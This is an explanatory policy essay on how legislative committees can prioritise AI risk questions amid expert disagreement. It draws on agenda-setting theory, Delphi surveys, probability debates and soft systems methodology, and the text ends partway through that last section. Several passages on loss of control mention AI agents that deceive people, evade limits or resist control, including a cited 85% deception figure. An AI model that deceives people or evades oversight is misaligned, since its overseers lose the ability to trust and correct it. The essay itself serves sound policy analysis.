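# How policymakers can decide which AI risk questions deserve attention under deep uncertainty

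## Choosing AI risk questions when experts disagree about the problem

An AI risk question is a question about possible harm from AI that a public body could investigate or act on, such as whether AI will displace many workers or whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Legislatures and regulators face many such questions but have the time, staff and money for only a few. Choosing which ones to put on the agenda is unusually hard for AI because the experts they would normally consult disagree about which dangers are real, how to describe them and what evidence would settle the matter.

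### Why attention runs short

In *The Politics of Attention*, a study of how the United States government sets priorities, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that legislators have too much information. A lack of it is seldom the main obstacle. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks, academics and citizens all press their findings on Congress, some of them solid and some poor or slanted. Legislators therefore spend more effort setting aside problems that can wait than searching for information. Most theories of decision-making leave out this step and explain only how to choose among solutions to a given problem.

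Winnowing does not reliably favour the gravest problems. A warning competes with everything else on the agenda, so Jones and Baumgartner expect the same warning to produce action when the agenda is quiet but not when it is crowded. Contested issues also take up more space on the agenda. Congressional committees can handle many issues at once, but Congress must decide on them one at a time. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) found that issues which drew more disagreement at the point of decision also drew more separate statements from committee members, attached to the committees' reports. The link was short-lived and was clearest in the environment, international affairs, and science and technology. A committee that takes up a disputed AI question should probably allow time for the dispute.

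Putting a question on the agenda, studying it and acting on it are also different things. A legislature puts a question on its agenda when it sets aside time and people for it, studies the question when those people gather and weigh evidence, and acts when it changes a law, a rule or a budget. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes agenda-setting from adoption, when government formally selects one of several competing policies.

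Events in Congress in 2026 show how wide the gap can be. In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. Later that month, News From The States, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs. In August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected federal bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images published without consent.

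People who doubt a particular danger may still have reason to support an inquiry into it. Evidence too weak to justify a law may be enough to justify an inquiry, because an inquiry takes some months of staff time and imposes no rules on anyone.

### Deep uncertainty and wicked problems

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from true uncertainty. Under risk, people know what might happen and how likely each outcome is. For example, if a car insurer knows that one car in a hundred crashes each year and that a crash costs £5,000, the expected annual cost is 0.01 × £5,000, or £50 per car. The insurer can compare this with the price of a safety device.

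Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities, how causes lead to effects, or how to value the results. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* includes the last three in its definition. Any of these gaps undermines the insurer's calculation, which multiplies each possible loss by its probability. The calculation cannot be done without probabilities, and it omits any outcome that nobody has thought of. People who value the results differently reach different totals from the same facts.

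Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that decisions about AI belong in this class for three reasons. "AI" has no agreed definition, so a decision-maker cannot tell where the problem stops. AI systems can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. The technology also moves fast enough that a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Nordström was writing about governments' own use of AI systems built for narrow purposes, but all three reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks.

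More research removes only some of this uncertainty. Nordström uses a classification from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which new information may reduce uncertainty about facts but generally not uncertainty about values. For example, measuring how often an automated hiring system rejects women does not determine which idea of fairness the law should adopt.

Planners faced this difficulty long before AI. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) used the term "wicked problems" (wicked meaning stubborn) for social problems that have no agreed statement and no definitive answer. In a chess puzzle, by contrast, everyone agrees on the problem and can see when a player has solved it. The way someone describes a wicked problem, called a framing, determines what they count as part of the problem, who they see as affected and which remedies come to mind. Someone who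 describes job displacement as a shortage of skills will think of retraining, while someone who describes it as a shift of bargaining power towards employers will think of labour law.

Framings can change while the technology stays much the same. Jones and Baumgartner recall that Americans saw nuclear power as scientific progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s many associated it with pollution, unsafe workplaces and the spread of weapons. New facts and opponents' arguments each caused part of the change.

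Brian Head and John Alford, whose work Nordström discusses, argue that problems are wicked by degrees, and that governments can find partial and provisional courses of action even where conclusive solutions are rare. Their view is milder than that of Rittel and Webber, who held that policies on social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false. Later scholars have retreated from that claim, which, taken literally, would leave a committee with no reason to prefer one choice to another. The milder view is more useful for setting an agenda because it allows that some questions are better choices than others, though the wording of each remains open to challenge.

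### How an issue gets its turn, and when

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book gives the best-known account of why some issues reach the agenda. Kingdon meant it for conditions of ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as situations with more than one way of thinking about the same problem. He described three streams: problems that people want government to deal with; proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier and sometimes for another purpose; and politics, which includes elections, public mood and the interests of those in office. An issue gets serious attention when the streams meet, and usually a persistent advocate has to bring them together. Kingdon called this occasion a policy window. Most windows close unused because attention moves elsewhere, and a proposal that nobody has prepared in advance tends to arrive too late.

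American laws on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners, fit this account well. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted more than 100 state bills on the subject in the first half of 2026 and 14 enacted laws. Most of the new laws built on two that California and New York had passed the year before, so legislators had a proposal ready. The politics also helped, because a presidential order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. Brennen thinks the subject would probably have drawn attention anyway. Over the same months, only one state came close to enacting a new safety law for the most powerful AI models.

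Kingdon's account explains how issues get attention, but not whether they deserve it. A serious danger can stay off the agenda because nobody has a workable proposal, while a minor one gets on because someone has already drafted a bill. A committee's inquiry may therefore become useful years later, when a policy window opens and no other findings are available.

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, users and whole industries depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control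 has become costly and slow". Collingridge did not put much hope in better forecasts. The remedies the paper lists include keeping several technical options open and making systems more tolerant of error, so that mistaken decisions can be corrected.

The dilemma is real, but it constrains regulators more in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, for instance by releasing a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where serious failures were hard to predict but competent organisations ran the systems and almost everyone agreed on strict control. They struggled when scientists had only just discovered how the harm came about, or when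 the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology.

The same article identifies another hard case, in which one name covers many different activities, and gives artificial intelligence as one example. A debate about "AI risk" in general can hide large differences in how each harm would come about and how severe it would be, and rules for "AI" in general can miss their target. Policymakers therefore have good reason to break the subject into separate questions before ranking them.

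### False alarms and missed warnings

A government can choose badly in two ways. It can respond to a false alarm, acting against a danger that turns out not to exist, or it can miss a warning, failing to act on credible early evidence of harm.

Jones and Baumgartner hold that governments are prone to both overreaction and underreaction, because they rarely respond in proportion to the strength of the signal. Their example of overreaction is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration justified by claims about weapons of mass destruction. Climate change is an example of underreaction. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the time the subject reached the policy agenda, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed two or three decades earlier that it could matter in practice.

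It is easy to mislabel a case as a false alarm or a missed warning. If a government acts and no disaster follows, the danger may have been imaginary, or the action may have worked. A disaster isn't always a missed warning either, since there may have been no credible evidence at the time.

Given the same evidence, a legislature with a lower threshold for acting will miss fewer real dangers but respond to more imaginary ones. How much evidence it should require therefore depends partly on how often governments have made each mistake. Further research can reduce both errors by improving the evidence, but it takes staff time that other questions also need.

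### A committee with eight questions and three inquiries

Suppose a legislative committee responsible for AI has staff for three inquiries, and members, officials and outside groups have proposed eight questions.

| Candidate question | What an inquiry would try to find out |
|---|---|
| AI-found weaknesses in software and cryptography | Can defenders repair the flaws that AI uncovers before attackers exploit them? |
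| AI help with biological weapons | Does AI enable people to make a weapon who could not otherwise have made one? |
| Loss of human control over AI agents | Could AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own act against people's wishes in ways that people cannot stop? |
| Job displacement | Will AI remove jobs faster than workers can move to new ones? |
| AI companions and children | Do chatbots that play the part of a friend harm the children who use them? |
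| Discrimination in automated decisions | Do systems that screen people for jobs, loans or benefits treat some groups unfairly? |
| Concentration of power in a few firms | Will control of AI give a handful of companies power that nobody can check? |
| False information in elections | Does AI-made material mislead enough voters to matter? |

This hypothetical committee's limits are close to those of real committees. In the British House of Commons, the smallest committee teams have about half a dozen staff, according to the Hansard Society's *Select Committees 40 years on*. The Institute for Government notes that some British committees hold many narrow inquiries and others hold a few broad ones. The hypothetical committee could also combine several questions into one broad inquiry, but it would learn less about each.

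The committee can choose three of the eight questions in 56 ways, and it has no common unit for comparing the questions. Job displacement might affect millions of people, and official statistics will record at least part of it. A biological attack might never happen, and past data are of little help in estimating its likelihood. The questions also overlap, since the firms that might gather too much power also build the agents that might escape control. The committee can leave out a question without judging the risk harmless. It may think that another body is better placed to deal with it, or that it would learn little from an inquiry.

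### Three methods, and how past cases can test them

Three methods address different parts of the committee's difficulty. Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology explores a messy situation by modelling it from several points of view and comparing the models with what happens. Scenario planning tests plans against several internally consistent accounts of the future instead of one forecast. Post-normal science is Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's approach to advice when facts are uncertain, values are disputed, stakes are high and decisions are urgent.

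Researchers have applied these methods to public policy. For example, Kerr (2025), in *Applying Systems Thinking and Participatory Design to Policy Development*, used a soft systems approach to look for ways to help female entrepreneurs in York and North Yorkshire. But most of the governments whose choices became well-known successes or failures did not use any of the three methods by name, whether they were dealing with embryo research, the ozone layer, mad cow disease, pandemic planning or AI.

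Governments' experience can still test these methods indirectly. Each method prescribes steps, such as asking people outside the usual circle of experts to check the evidence. Researchers can check whether a government took such steps by other means, and then look at what followed. A method gains some support if governments that took its steps tended to choose well, and loses some if they chose badly or if others did equally well without those steps.

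Comparisons of past cases are weak evidence. People who study a past case know which warning proved right, so that warning looks clearer to them than it did to officials who were hearing many others. Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because alarms that officials examined and quietly dropped leave little trace. And governments differ in so many ways that a handful of cases cannot prove that a particular step caused a good result.

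Even when a decision about risk turns out well, luck may be the reason. In the 1970s some biologists feared that experiments combining the genes of different organisms might cause a catastrophe, and later a few physicists had similar fears about new particle colliders. Experts assessed the risks in both cases, the research went ahead and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows that the assessments may have been sound, or that the researchers may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky. Because the outcome fits both explanations equally well, past cases are more useful when records show what officials knew at the time and why they chose as they did.

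## Finding out what the experts disagree about

The committee first finds out what the experts disagree about on each of its eight questions. Two economists who give opposite answers on job displacement may be counting different things, reading different data or expecting different reactions from employers. They may also agree on all of that but care about different workers. Research would help with only some of these disagreements, so a committee that skips this step can spend a whole inquiry on a dispute that no evidence will settle.

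### Five kinds of disagreement

A dispute about AI risk may concern definitions, facts, models of cause and effect, values, or whose harm counts. Most disputes mix several of these.

People disagree about definitions when they use the same word for different things. If one witness counts only redundancies as displacement and another includes school-leavers whom firms never hired, their figures will differ even if they read the same statistics. The committee can easily fix this by rewriting the question to name an outcome, a place and a date. It should do so early, because until then it cannot tell whether the witnesses disagree about anything else.

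Factual disagreements are about what has happened or is happening now, such as how many firms have cut staff after adopting AI. Surveys, experiments and company records can narrow these disagreements, and inquiries are good at collecting such evidence.

Two experts can agree on every measurement and still expect different futures because they have different models of cause and effect. More of the same data will seldom resolve the disagreement, since each can explain it with their own model. A committee can make more progress by asking each side for a prediction that the other would reject, preferably one that can be tested within a year or two. If the feared outcome is decades away, forecasters can use conditional trees, which link it to earlier events.

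Members disagree about values when they accept the same forecast but weigh the predicted outcomes differently. One member might accept less job security in exchange for cheaper medical care, and another might not. Advisers can describe the trade-off, but elected members have to decide whether to make it.

Before anyone weighs harms, somebody has already decided whose harms to include. An inquiry into job losses may count workers in its own country and leave out call-centre staff abroad who serve the same customers. Better data cannot settle that choice. The committee should hear from people who are usually left out, and record its reasons if it still excludes them.

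Asking witnesses what they would conclude from a particular finding can help policymakers identify why they disagree. If both sides would revise their views in the same direction, they disagree about a fact. If they would explain the finding in opposite ways, they hold different models. If neither side would change its view, the dispute is probably about values or about whose harm counts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar exercise in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They think decision-makers gain more from knowing whether experts differ over facts, theories or values than from a consensus.

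### Sorting two of the committee's questions

The table applies the five kinds to job displacement and to loss of control over AI agents.

| Kind of disagreement | Job displacement | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Does a pay cut count, or only a lost job? | Does an agent that ignores one instruction count, or only one that nobody can shut down? |
| Facts | How many jobs have firms cut because of AI? | How often do today's agents deceive people or evade limits? |
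| Models of cause and effect | Will firms reorganise around AI within years or over decades? | Could an agent that resists control in a test also do so against alert people and institutions? |
| Values | How much job security is cheaper output worth? | How much benefit should society give up to reduce a small chance of irreversible harm? |
| Whose harm counts | Workers abroad? People not yet in work? | Future generations? AI systems themselves? |

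Early figures cannot settle how quickly AI will displace jobs, because people on both sides of the dispute expect little effect at first. Sarma and colleagues cite research on Denmark that found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024, before firms had today's AI agents. People who expect slow change can take this as confirmation, but those who expect rapid change can reply that American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they first adopted electricity. The two sides disagree about whether more capable AI will get round obstacles such as regulation, cost and staff resistance, so the committee might learn more by asking why particular firms have not yet reorganised.

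Experiments on loss of control are weak in a different way, because they measure behaviour in artificial conditions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time. Experts still do not know when a model would begin to deceive people in ordinary use, or how society would respond. More tests could make the 85% figure more precise without answering either question.

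### How far definitions explain the dispute

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, can change greatly with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey they discuss, AI researchers gave the date by which they saw a 50% chance of various milestones. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many forecasters now expect these milestones much sooner, but the 69-year gap still illustrates the effect of wording. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

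Forecasters often treat three events as one: an AI system first gains a capability, firms adopt it widely, and the economy or national security visibly changes. These events can happen years apart, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The distinction also affects which evidence policymakers need. An AI agent could become dangerous before its developer releases it, whereas workers lose jobs only when employers use the technology. In war games that RAND held in 2024, players' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

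Experts can agree on a definition and still disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Sarma and colleagues do not estimate how much of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. Their review synthesises other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction.

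They trace the remaining disagreement to three disputes: whether larger versions of today's models will be enough for AGI, how quickly the economy would absorb it, and how fast AI would improve once it matched people. All three are mainly about cause and effect. The third is also partly factual, because the speed of improvement depends on how much AI research AI systems already do. AI companies hold the best data on this, and independent forecasters can only ask for it, while a legislature may be able to require its disclosure.

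### The MIT Delphi study

A committee short of time might prefer to have experts rank the risks directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), known as the MIT Delphi study, attempted this. A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's. This one drew 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 people completing all three. Between rounds, the experts saw the spread of answers and read one another's anonymous reasons.

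The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risk, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

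Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
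| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, and the intervals overlap, so their order means very little. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, but five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

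These percentages depend heavily on what counted as a catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000, and a very costly wave of fraud would fall into the same class as a pandemic that killed more than a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that the harm from permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. Two experts who both answered 15% may have had quite different events in mind, and so disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe.

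The make-up of the panel may have pushed the estimates up. Its members were chosen for their expertise in AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts. Some nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues reply that their averages are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a loose check, since a panel that answered 15% would pass it if the platforms put the chance at 2%.

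The experts' answers also varied widely around the averages. They differed most over how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without precedent, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Overreliance on AI, which covers much of the committee's question about children and AI companions, ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity, so the severity scale may have missed some of what worried the experts.

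Saeri and colleagues see disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, and disagreement about who should take responsibility for it as largely about values. They also settled in advance whose harm counted, because their scale left out harm to animals and AI systems. Experts asked about the welfare of AI systems disagreed about how to interpret the question.

The study is less useful for ranking risks than its headline suggests. Of the 24 risks, 18 pass the 10% threshold, so the committee cannot use it to choose three. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the scale could move risks across the threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most systems of risk governance would treat a chance that high over five years as intolerable. That is a reason to act on many risks, but it doesn't show which should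 come first. The study's categories also fit the committee's list poorly, because one of them combines cyberattacks with biological weapons. Finally, the experts judged how bad each risk was, but not which remedies would work.

The study is more useful for checking what the committee has left out. If the committee omitted both job displacement and concentration of power, it would have to explain why, because the panel still considered both grave after mitigation.

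### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

An adversarial collaboration goes further than a Delphi study by having people with opposing views work together to find what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one between people concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and sceptics, and published the results in a journal in 2025. According to Lohn, the concerned group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

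The two groups' reasons suggest that they had different models of cause and effect. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A clearer definition of catastrophe would probably not have resolved the disagreement, because the groups differed over how much to trust a theory that nobody can yet test.

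Long discussion does not seem to resolve such disagreements. Sarma and colleagues note that AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) still disagreed widely after months of structured debate in a forecasting tournament, another of the institute's exercises. The institute has since begun to survey a panel of experts repeatedly. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to become comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but the experts differed widely about particular scientific milestones.

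The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, accepts that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late to act. But it argues that governments have to set priorities and are not expected to prepare for every conceivable threat, such as an alien invasion. A probability can rest on a record of past cases, as a car insurer's does, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's forecast of an asteroid's path does. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither, so they rely on personal judgement. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that the public easily mistakes such a figure for a measured likelihood,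 when it expresses only how confident the speaker is.

In comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, some readers discussed the idea that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high. A government that ignores the estimates still has to choose a policy, since leaving AI unrestricted is itself one.

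Another reply is that a rough range may be enough. *high level overview on how to go about estimating p doom*, a guide for forecasters, advises them to settle first which probabilities would change a decision, and to stop if every plausible estimate lies on the same side. The committee could apply this to an inquiry. If it thinks that even a one-in-2,000 chance of existential catastrophe justifies some months of staff time, then the sceptics' estimate of one in 1,000 already justifies the inquiry, and the 250-fold gap between estimates does not matter. The gap would matter for a costly law with a threshold of perhaps 5%, because the estimates fall on either side of it.

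Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against using a single probability to rank questions or justify a law, and weaker against using a range to decide whether a subject deserves any study. Even if a probability were accurate, the committee would still need to know whether a particular policy would change it. As Sarma and colleagues observe, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in answering that.

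### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes separating the strength of the evidence for a claim from the strength of the evidence against it, which a single probability combines. Belief, in this technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for the claim. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it from 1. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance.

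Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can correctly describe the chance of rolling a star with three different numbers, each answering a different question. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star among six sides. The plausibility is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones might have a star. The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the hidden sides resemble those you have seen.

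The same method applies to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An expert divides a total of 1 between evidence for the claim (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*). Lohn chose the illustrative values below to reproduce the two groups' probabilities of 0.1% and 25%.

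| Claim | For (*C*) | Against (*N*) | Ignorance (*I*) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Catastrophe, sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophe, concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

In this illustration, both groups find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak. They differ because the sceptics think they have good evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks little is known either way. A committee would therefore do better to ask the sceptics why they are so confident of safety. If it heard only "0.1%" and "25%", it would question witnesses about the case for catastrophe instead. Nobody put these questions to the actual groups, though, and Lohn infers from their stated reasons that their levels of belief probably did differ.

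The method becomes less reliable when analysts combine several experts' answers. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 0.32, and its plausibility is 1. If both instead assign the rest to safety, the result depends on the rule used to combine their answers. Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between the experts and rescales the remainder, makes belief and plausibility both 0.042. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Experts who have read the same papers are not independent, so combining their answers requires another rule.

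Lohn concedes that the rules can produce strange results and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. But a committee can usefully ask each witness how strong the evidence is for and against this happening, and compare the answers without combining them. If belief is low and plausibility high, the witness sees little evidence either way, and an inquiry makes sense only if somebody could find more in the time available.

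### Two positions from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 two groups published very different views of what governments should prepare for. One was the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They think companies are not on track to make such systems safe, so they call for a pause or a much slower pace.

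Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

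The new forecast was an abrupt change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly earlier dates than before, and even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group evidently changes its mind when new facts arrive, but a forecast that one report can move this far is a poor basis for a fixed ranking of questions.

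Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society. They think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to test drugs faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI in this respect with electricity and the internet. The 2026 article calls for reformed institutions and greater resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand harm.

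The two groups disagree partly because they use different definitions. Lifland and colleagues mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss when society will change. AI could automate research in 2027, and hospitals and courts could still change slowly for years afterwards.

They also disagree about a factual question, how close AI is to doing research on its own. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI can speed up human researchers a great deal without being able to replace them, so this result is compatible with METR's estimate, but it casts some doubt on predicting full automation by extending the speed-up in a straight line.

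Their deepest disagreement is about cause and effect, specifically whether very capable AI can get around slow institutions. If it can, then slowing its development is the main protection, as Lifland and colleagues believe. If institutions continue to limit what AI can do in the world, a government has more time and more places to intervene. Values play a smaller part, and neither argument depends on whose harm counts. Kapoor and colleagues treat delayed benefits as a serious loss and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example, whereas Lifland and colleagues would accept delay to avoid losing control.

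On loss of control, the committee could start with the factual dispute, since company records and repeated tests might narrow that dispute within months. It could ask Kapoor and colleagues whether they would change their view if reviewers began to accept AI agents' papers, and Lifland and colleagues whether they would change theirs if the speed-up at Anthropic faded. Sarma and colleagues advise naming such observations in advance as triggers for reassessment. The same evidence would be less useful for settling disagreements about job displacement, because Kapoor and colleagues expect employers to adapt slowly even if AI research accelerates.

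## Defining the problem from several points of view with soft systems methodology

A committee that knows why experts disagree still has to decide what its inquiry will ask. Suppose it has chosen to study loss of control over AI agents. Members who think of an agent as a product will want test results, while those who think of it as a possible enemy will want to question the security services. Soft systems methodology lets the committee compare these points of view before it decides how to word its question.

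### Where the method came from

In the mid-1960s Lancaster University created a postgraduate department of systems engineering. Its head, Gwilym Jenkins, hired Peter Checkland, a chemist who had managed a research group in industry. According to Hindle's *Introduction to Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland and colleagues such as Brian Wilson wanted to know whether systems engineering would work on the problems managers usually face. They tried it in hundreds of projects with companies, public bodies and charities, and concluded that it did not work for such problems.

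Systems engineers name a system, define its objectives and then design it to meet them. Bell Telephone developed this approach from its own projects. It suits a telephone network because hardly anyone disputes the network's purpose, but managers often face disputes about purpose. *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) gives the example of a prison, which one person sees as punishment and another as rehabilitation. An engineer who designs the best possible prison for either purpose favours one person's view over the other's.

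The Lancaster researchers kept the engineers' models but stopped treating them as descriptions of the world. They might model a prison as if it existed only to punish, model it again as if it existed only to rehabilitate, and then use both models to question people about the actual prison. Each model rests on a single worldview, a set of assumptions that makes one description of a problem seem sensible to people who share them. Real people and institutions mix several worldviews, so no such model can match them exactly.

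### Finding out about the situation

Users of the method find out about a situation, build models, discuss them and act, though in practice they move back and forth between these activities. They usually begin with a rich picture, a large informal drawing of the people and organisations involved, how they are connected and where they clash. Checkland and Poulter draw one for a head teacher who must choose a school meals provider. It includes the county's catering company, an employee who is leaving that company and wants the contract, parents who want healthier food, pupils who want burgers, and a chairman of governors who runs a catering firm. Readers can take in all these relationships at once more easily from a drawing than from a page of prose.

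Hindle recommends that groups of no more than four spend one to three hours drawing a rich picture and finish with a written list of issues, because people who did not help draw the picture find it hard to interpret. Participants should also avoid deciding at this stage what "the problem" is.

The AI committee's picture might show the companies that build agents, the firms and departments that use them, the businesses that rent out computing power, outside testers, the security services, and people whose benefits or jobs depend on an agent's decisions. Members could draw an arrow to each agent from everyone who can switch it off. If they didn't know who could switch off some of the agents, they would add that to the list of issues.

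Checkland and Poulter add three analyses to the picture. Analysis One identifies who asked for the study, who is carrying it out, and who has a stake in the result. They call the last group issue owners, and insist that it always include someone other than whoever asked for the study. They also advise checking that the staff and time available match the ambition of the study, which is good advice for a committee that can run only three inquiries.

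Analysis Two describes culture in terms of the roles people occupy, the behaviour others expect of them, and the standards by which others judge them. For example, members of some legislatures expect committees to publish unanimous reports, which makes it harder for a committee to pursue a question that splits the parties. The analyst keeps a dated file and adds to it after every meeting or interview.

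Analysis Three examines politics by asking what gives people power in the situation and how they get it, protect it and pass it on. During one project at a consultancy, two managers argued in an interview, and one told the other, "you're NKT; I'm KT", meaning "never knew Tom" and "knew Tom". Tom was the firm's dead founder, and the researchers learned that no change would succeed there without the support of those who had known him. With AI agents, the equivalent source of power might be having worked with an unreleased model, since people who have can contradict anyone who has not.

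### Three worldviews on loss of control

The next step is to write a root definition, a sentence that describes one purposeful activity from one worldview. Checkland and Poulter suggest the form "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R", which covers what people do, how and why. They then check the definition against six elements, abbreviated CATWOE: customers, actors, transformation, worldview, owner and environmental constraints. "Customers" includes anyone the activity harms as well as those it benefits.

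A member who sees loss of control as a matter of product safety, the outlook behind much of the EU's AI Act, might write this root definition: *a system owned by a regulator to keep uncontrollable agents off the market, by testing agents before release and recalling those that fail in use, in order to protect the people and businesses that rely on them.*

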